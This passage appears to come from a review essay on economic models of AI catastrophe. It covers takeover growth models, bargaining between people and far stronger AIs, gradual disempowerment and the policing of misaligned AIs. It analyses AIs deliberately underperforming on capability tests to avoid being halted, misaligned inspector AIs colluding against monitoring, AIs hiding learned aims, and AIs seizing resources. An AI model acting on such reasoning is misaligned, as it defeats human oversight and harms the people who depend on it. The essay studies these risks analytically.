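That conclusion seems too strong. People could hold back growth only if the number of decisions they had to make rose with output. The shareholders of a large company vote once a year however many products it sells, so their votes don't slow its growth more as it adds products. If people could set an AI's goals and inspect the results at fixed intervals, they might keep control and most of the growth. The growth model can't show whether they could keep that arrangement against an AI with other aims.

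### When people would refuse the technology

Growiec and Prettner next ask when a planner would be better off without the AI. Their preferred case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after a takeover. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if people have at least 196 years before it happens. If the danger comes entirely at the moment of takeover, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28 percent. (One passage prints this as 0.0028 percent, but the tables and the paper's summary give 0.28 percent.) If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner always refuses the AI.

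These limits are far stricter than Jones's. With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts about 0.001 percent for 30 percent growth. Most of the gap comes from how the models value life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone with $47,000 a year could stay alive on $1 a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 years if γ is 2, compared with 6 years in Jones's model, a figure based on what regulators use.

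The next table recalculates the limits with a value of 6, leaving everything else in the model unchanged.

| γ | Largest immediate risk, as published | Earliest date for certain extinction, as published | Largest immediate risk, year of life worth 6 | Earliest date, year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% | 63 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% | 85 years |

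People in *The Economics of p(doom)* refuse nearly all risk because their risk aversion is above 1 and they are, in effect, almost as well off as anyone could ever be. Risk aversion above 1 isn't enough on its own. With the lower value of life, the decision becomes close, because the planner's limit of 16 percent falls within the range of 10 to 25 percent that the paper attributes to the heads of leading AI companies.

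A second choice works in the other direction. The planner compares a takeover with growth of 1.75 percent, which leaves out what may be the best alternative, a transformative AI that people control. The tree includes a branch with such an AI, where growth is faster than 1.75 percent. If growth on that branch were 5 percent, the limit would fall from 16 percent to 10 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger, using logarithmic utility here to be conservative. To avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds because, when consumption grows at 30 percent a year, someone who gives up that much is always about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. It is also the price of removing all of the risk, which may not be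 possible. Even so, actual spending has been far lower. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but even 1 percent of American GDP would be roughly $300 billion.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives, rather than the representative person, to make the decision, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

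### How much future people count

Whether a planner who cares more about the future takes fewer risks with it depends on when the danger comes and what benefits the AI offers.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5 percent accepts a 34 percent chance of extinction at takeover in exchange for 30 percent growth. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the planner accepts an 88 percent chance, because the wealth of later centuries counts for more. If extinction is certain but delayed, the impatient planner accepts it if the delay is at least 30 years, while the patient one requires at least 267. When utility has a ceiling, a very patient planner is also more cautious about immediate risks, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling and the planner is willing to wait.

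The result reverses again if AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, with mortality included, the value placed on the future falls by only 0.55 percent for each year ahead without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI is then worth about 11 times as much, and with γ = 2 the planner accepts up to a 91 percent chance of extinction. Without the fall in mortality, the limit is about 3 percent.

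The 91 percent figure is hard to take seriously as advice. It arises because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever and its future size outweighs everything else. Jones shows that the accepted risk is still very high without this faster growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who doesn't discount the future at all accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. This result again assumes that people can't get the longer lives later and more safely.

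The value of preventing an AI catastrophe also depends on the other risks humanity faces. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, overstate the value of reducing one risk when they ignore the risks that would remain. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk each year from other causes, it can expect to last about 100 more years, so preventing an AI catastrophe today saves about a century. At 0.001 percent, it saves about 100,000 years. People who think this century is unusually dangerous therefore need a reason to expect safety afterward, such as the Kuznets curve, before they can claim that the whole future is at stake. Jones's spending model doesn't depend on this, since its baseline ignores future people.

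### Where the hazard comes from

Most of these models assume a level of danger rather than deriving it. Jones describes his hazards of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose their constants so that today's hazard matches a well-known figure from the economics of climate change. Growiec and Prettner go further by specifying what a misaligned AI would maximize and why people would get nothing from it. But they assume that the AI has already taken over, and they also supply the probability of that themselves.

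The harm from a takeover also depends on what would follow. These models usually treat a bad takeover as extinction and assign it a utility of zero. In Thompson's games, a powerful AI might instead tax people and keep them alive.

In Jones's utility function with γ = 2, people have a utility of 6 today and could approach 7 if all went well. If failure means extinction, they should accept at most a 14 percent chance of it. If failure means an AI that leaves them a quarter of what they consume now, their utility would be 3, and they should accept up to 25 percent. If it leaves them a tenth, their utility would be −3, which is worse than death in this model, and the limit falls to 10 percent. To choose among these limits, a planner would need a model of whether the AI gains more from people's work or from the land they live on.

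## Where economists and alignment researchers disagree about the models

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that people worried about AI had never put their argument into a formal model. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks they need to make a more convincing case. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying that after 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He said that for Covid and climate change, people can judge many models and compare them with data.

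Cowen was wrong that no model existed. Armstrong and colleagues had modeled a race between AI developers ten years earlier, and in 2017 Gans modeled a paperclip AI seizing resources. But nobody had tested these models against data, and the later growth models still rely on assumed hazard rates.

One reader of the post had built a simulation in which AIs become better aligned at first, then much worse once they are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader reported that Cowen found it cool but didn't count it as evidence. Another reader objected that nobody knows what future AIs will want, so any mathematical model would only give a false impression of knowledge. This objection is a good reason to distrust the numbers in such models, but not the reasoning from their assumptions to their conclusions.

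### A market in which one buyer can kill the others

A reply on LessWrong used a textbook economic model. Each consumer owns some of every good, always wants more, and trades at market prices. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading starts and take what they own. The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

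Introductory economics proves that trade is better than isolation, but the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) that killing people and taking their possessions can be better for an AI than either. Suppose there are 10 units of land and 10 of energy. The AI starts with 2 units of land and 8 of energy, people own the rest, and both sides have a utility of √(land × energy). The AI's utility is 4 if they don't trade, 5 if they trade so that each side has 5 units of each good, and 10 if the AI kills people and takes everything.

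The LessWrong post concedes that adding the option of violence feels almost like cheating. It was meant to show that agents in most economic models refrain from violence only because the models don't allow it, and to make skeptics name the assumption they reject. They could reject the assumption that the AI loses nothing by killing people, that it always succeeds, or that nobody produces anything, so no output is lost when people die. In the post's example, the AI would rather trade if fighting destroyed more than half of all the goods, or if it had less than an even chance of winning and would lose everything if it failed.

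The model makes it harder to argue that an AI with unlimited wants would prefer trade no matter how strong it was. It doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it leaves open the factual question of whether an AI could win a conflict.

### Capital or a new kind of agent

Economists usually distinguish labor, the work people do, from capital, such as the machines people own. Byrnes thinks this habit leads them to treat future AI as capital, like an injection-molding machine. He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. Factories could produce it as they do machines, but it would make decisions and learn new jobs like a worker.

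Byrnes also argues that the market for such AIs can't reach an equilibrium. A growing human population creates new work as well as new workers, so AIs might not become less valuable as their numbers grow. Each AI would also become cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience, so making more would always be profitable. A commenter replied that supply can equal demand at every moment while both keep growing, and that shortages of chips or electricity could raise costs. The commenter is right about the meaning of equilibrium, and economists routinely study growing economies this way. How fast AIs could build more AIs is still an open factual question.

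Models that treat AI as capital can still produce worrying results. Restrepo models AGI as computing power with no aims of its own and finds that workers' share of income falls toward zero. But this approach obscures whether people or AIs own the computers. In an economy that produces 100 and pays workers 5, people receive all 100 if they own the computers, but only 5 if AIs keep what the computers earn. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks economists to state whether the AIs in their models own capital and whether their spending counts as consumption.

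A model can use both descriptions. In Pinter's, firms own the computing capacity and the AI decides how to use it. The more serious problem is that many economists never consider an AI that could do everything people can. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like with such an AI. He now thinks it might arrive, and that things "would go bananas" if it did.

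Academic publishing may contribute to the gap. An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay complained that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors avoid risk. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* says that economists like to study trade-offs, so papers about extreme outcomes such as extinction may be hard to publish.

### Property when one side is far stronger

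Hanson hopes that people could live alongside AIs under a law that all sides accept, much as retired people live off property that younger, stronger people could take but mostly don't. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AIs would have a reason to support such a law because it would protect them from one another.

Kulveit answers that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs, and that it depends on someone having the power to enforce it. An economist who assumes that property is secure therefore also assumes something about who governs.

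*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this dispute as a bargaining problem. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. People could therefore accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI existed, if refusing it would be even worse for them.

Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its maximum output that the AI could produce without people's help, and γ the fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them at least *x* only if

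*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, so they need only 20 percent of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 90 percent of its output alone and people could destroy 15 percent, it would lose 25 percent without an agreement. That is more than the 20 percent people need, so an agreement is possible. If the AI stops needing people altogether, it would lose only the 15 percent they could destroy, and people end up worse off than before. If its output then grows tenfold while people can do only the same amount of damage, the loss falls to 1.5 percent.

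Mohseni explicitly assumes that more capable AIs will need people less and have less to fear from them. The model also allows for a harmless AI that can get what it wants without touching anything people own. If another AI enforces the law, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. AIs that want protection from one another could also set up courts that ignore people.

### Aims that nobody chose

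Gans, Thompson and Pinter each write down the AI's objective and then calculate what it does. This is the only way to get a definite prediction, and it seems reasonable to anyone who agrees with the computer scientist Yann LeCun that AIs will stay subservient because people set their goals. Alignment researchers object that developers train an AI without choosing its goals directly. Salib gives the example of an AI that learned to collect useless keys. The AI may also hide what it has learned.

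Economists have methods for studying agents with hidden aims, and Bergemann and colleagues apply them to AI. But the designer in such a model usually starts with a list of possible AIs and the probability of each, while alignment researchers worry about AIs whose aims nobody thought to list.

Mohseni shows that even a test of ability can fail for reasons unrelated to an AI's aims. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and staying in operation is worth 10 to the AI. Suppose also that the test exposes an AI that underperforms on purpose 30 percent of the time. Underperforming is then worth 7 on average, so a capable AI does it whenever it would lose less than that by doing so. This requires highly capable AIs to be rare enough that people don't halt every AI they test. AIs that care about people would do the same if they valued staying in operation, so catching an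 AI at this wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

People's aims may change too. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what the child wants by persuasion or just by offering new experiences. If an AI persuaded people to want whatever was cheapest to provide, welfare would rise in a model that measures it by how well people satisfy their wants. An economist who claims that people will be better off in a century has to account for this, though one forecasting next year's wages can safely leave it out.

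### Rewards in place of shared aims

Economists point out that people cooperate every day with strangers who don't share their goals. Hanson makes a version of this point when he argues that smarter agents don't make delegation harder. The guide for economists mentions a result by the economist Carroll that suggests how much rewards can achieve. When a principal doesn't know everything an agent could do, the best contract gives the agent a fixed fraction of the output.

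Say a company gives an AI half of whatever the AI earns, and knows of one plan that would earn 100 and cost the AI 20. The AI would gain 30 from that plan, so it will choose a different one only if it gains at least 30. The other plan must then earn at least 60, so the company gets at least 30 even if the company could not have foreseen the plan.

But the result assumes that no action can severely harm the principal. If some plan earns 70 and does 1,000 worth of damage that the AI doesn't share, the guarantee no longer holds. The guide lists the best contract for that case as an open question. Economists and alignment researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether such plans exist.

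If rewards and threats stop working, people depend on the AI's caring about them. Mohseni calculates how much it has to care once it needs nothing from people and has nearly all the bargaining power. Let κ be what the AI can produce toward its own goal with one unit of resources, and *v* what one more unit would add to people's welfare when they are exactly as well off as before AI. The weight the AI must put on people's welfare, with the rest on its own goal, is

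κ/(κ + *v*).

In the earlier example, *v* is about 1.84, so the AI must put a weight of 84 percent on people's welfare if κ is 10, 98 percent if κ is 100, and 99.8 percent if κ is 1,000. The exact percentages depend on the units, so only the trend means much. If *v* grows as fast as κ, however, the weight stays at 84 percent. The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on AIs finding uses for resources that become ever more valuable relative to what people could do with them.

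### One AI or many

The AI in the LessWrong model has no equally powerful rivals. Economists often expect powerful AIs to restrain one another, as companies and countries do. The LessWrong post replies that AIs that each wanted people's resources could agree to split those resources, especially if only a few companies made all the leading AIs.

Rivalry among AIs doesn't help people much in Mohseni's model either. AIs that compete for people's help will pay more for it, but never more than it is worth to them. If an AI could produce 90 percent of its output alone, people's help is worth at most 10 percent of the resources. Competition among people makes things worse, because if the AI can buy the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, such as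 chips, might do well while everyone else did badly. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the most powerful AIs bring no economic benefit to weaker agents in any equilibrium.

A population of AIs could also police itself. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20 percent of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If inspectors catch 80 percent of misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what those AIs have, misaligned AIs lose 40 percent on average, so they die out. But if the inspectors come from the same population and misaligned inspectors report nobody, the chance of being caught falls as misaligned AIs spread. In this example, they take over once they make up more than half the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing inspectors from outside the population.

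The number of competitors may be unclear. Kulveit notes that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, while market models usually assume that the players can be counted. A thousand copies of one model, each running a firm, might compete as separate managers would or cooperate as if one manager ran every firm. Experiments could help show whether, for a particular kind of AI, it matters more that single-AI models leave out rivalry or that models with countless small AIs leave out collusion.

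### Time to correct mistakes

Cowen thinks AI will change the economy slowly. In an interview on Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen* page, he said the bottleneck is how quickly people adopt AI, not how good it is. He compared the change to the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth in the United States by about half a percentage point. If he is right, people will see many small failures before they face a large one.

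Byrnes is thinking of AIs that could start their own companies without waiting for existing ones to adopt them. He also warns against judging the pace of change by GDP, which may not reflect the importance of a very cheap technology. A commenter disagreed and expected AI to show up in real GDP if it transformed many industries.

How much warning people get depends heavily on how fast AIs' share of the economy grows. Suppose it takes five years to pass and enforce a law, and people need it in force before AIs control half the economy. If the AIs' share grows by 10 percent a year, people can wait until it reaches 31 percent to start on the law. If it doubles every year, they have to start when it is only 1.6 percent, which may be before most of them see a problem.

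Mohseni adds that people can lose their leverage before they run out of time. An AI that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people might stop its development even when both sides would gain from continuing. A binding commitment would solve this problem, but people are most likely to get a good one while they can still halt development.

### What a model may leave out

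Evidence could in principle settle how fast AIs can multiply, whether they collude and whether training gives them hidden aims, but whether a model should treat property, preferences or the number of AIs as fixed depends on what the model is for. Kulveit accepts narrow models with clearly marked assumptions but objects when economists present them as forecasts. If a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent.

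That figure exaggerates the problem, since a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. If every mistaken assumption reversed the conclusion, two mistakes would cancel out and the forecast would be right about half the time, though it would still be useless as a guide. The same arithmetic counts against any catastrophe scenario that needs ten uncertain steps.

### Losing influence to AIs that obey

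*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) challenges both fields. According to the guide for economists, the paper argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need their work. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, that reason would weaken, even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked.

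People could lose their influence this way and still live comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines survivors as permanently disempowered if they lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers learn to align AIs with their users, and he doubts that people would survive it for long.

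This challenges alignment researchers, because aligning every AI with its operator wouldn't be enough, and economists, because their models often take for granted the institutions that would stop working. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) adds AIs that act for people to the standard theory of competitive markets, and measures the gap between each AI's objective and the welfare of the person it serves while holding people's rights fixed. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when those rights lose their force, which could occur even if every gap were zero.

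In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and people can tax any AIs that earn income. Because people will have the money, he argues, they will also decide which culture sells. He doesn't see why the few dozen heads of leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, since they will have truthful AI advisers to warn them if alignment works. He thinks that power concentrated in a few people's hands, or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AIs.

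He also makes the best case he can for the other side. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, people who let slightly misaligned AIs run things might get ahead of those who don't, then adopt beliefs that justify that choice. Suppose cautious people start with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while the others earn 15 percent. After 30 years, the cautious people are more than four times as rich as they were at the start but own only 37 percent of the total.

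Davidson's reply is convincing about the small group at the top, but it gives little reassurance to anyone else. Mohseni's model also covers the case where AI is only a tool. The people who control the AI then take its place in the bargaining, and everyone else depends on having leverage over them or on their goodwill.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation through which AIs could act, and considers the objection that such corporations would speed up disempowerment. It answers that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political. That may be true, but political remedies depend on the state continuing to respond to voters, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

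Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He finds it implausible that societies would slide toward disaster without serious opposition. In his view, accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of losing control to AI could therefore set off resistance, or a major social conflict, before control was lost. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, though Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

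There is little direct evidence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AIs. If those teams work faster but their output no longer reflects what their human members value, competition could spread the problem while people are still formally in charge.

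### The post-growth view

A minority of economists and environmental researchers think both fields start from the wrong goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI inside an economy built around growth increases social, environmental and existential risks. They would replace optimizing with satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough outcome. They also want society to treat AI as a commons and to favor tools that increase people's autonomy rather than AIs that act on their own.

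Some of this fits earlier models well, such as Gans's, in which the paperclip AI leaves people their resources if its payoff levels off early enough. O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on resource use, because efficiency gains tend to increase total consumption. If new chips halve the energy per query and people then make three times as many queries, energy use rises by half without a cap. Like the town's water tax, a cap would work only on companies and AIs that a government could control.
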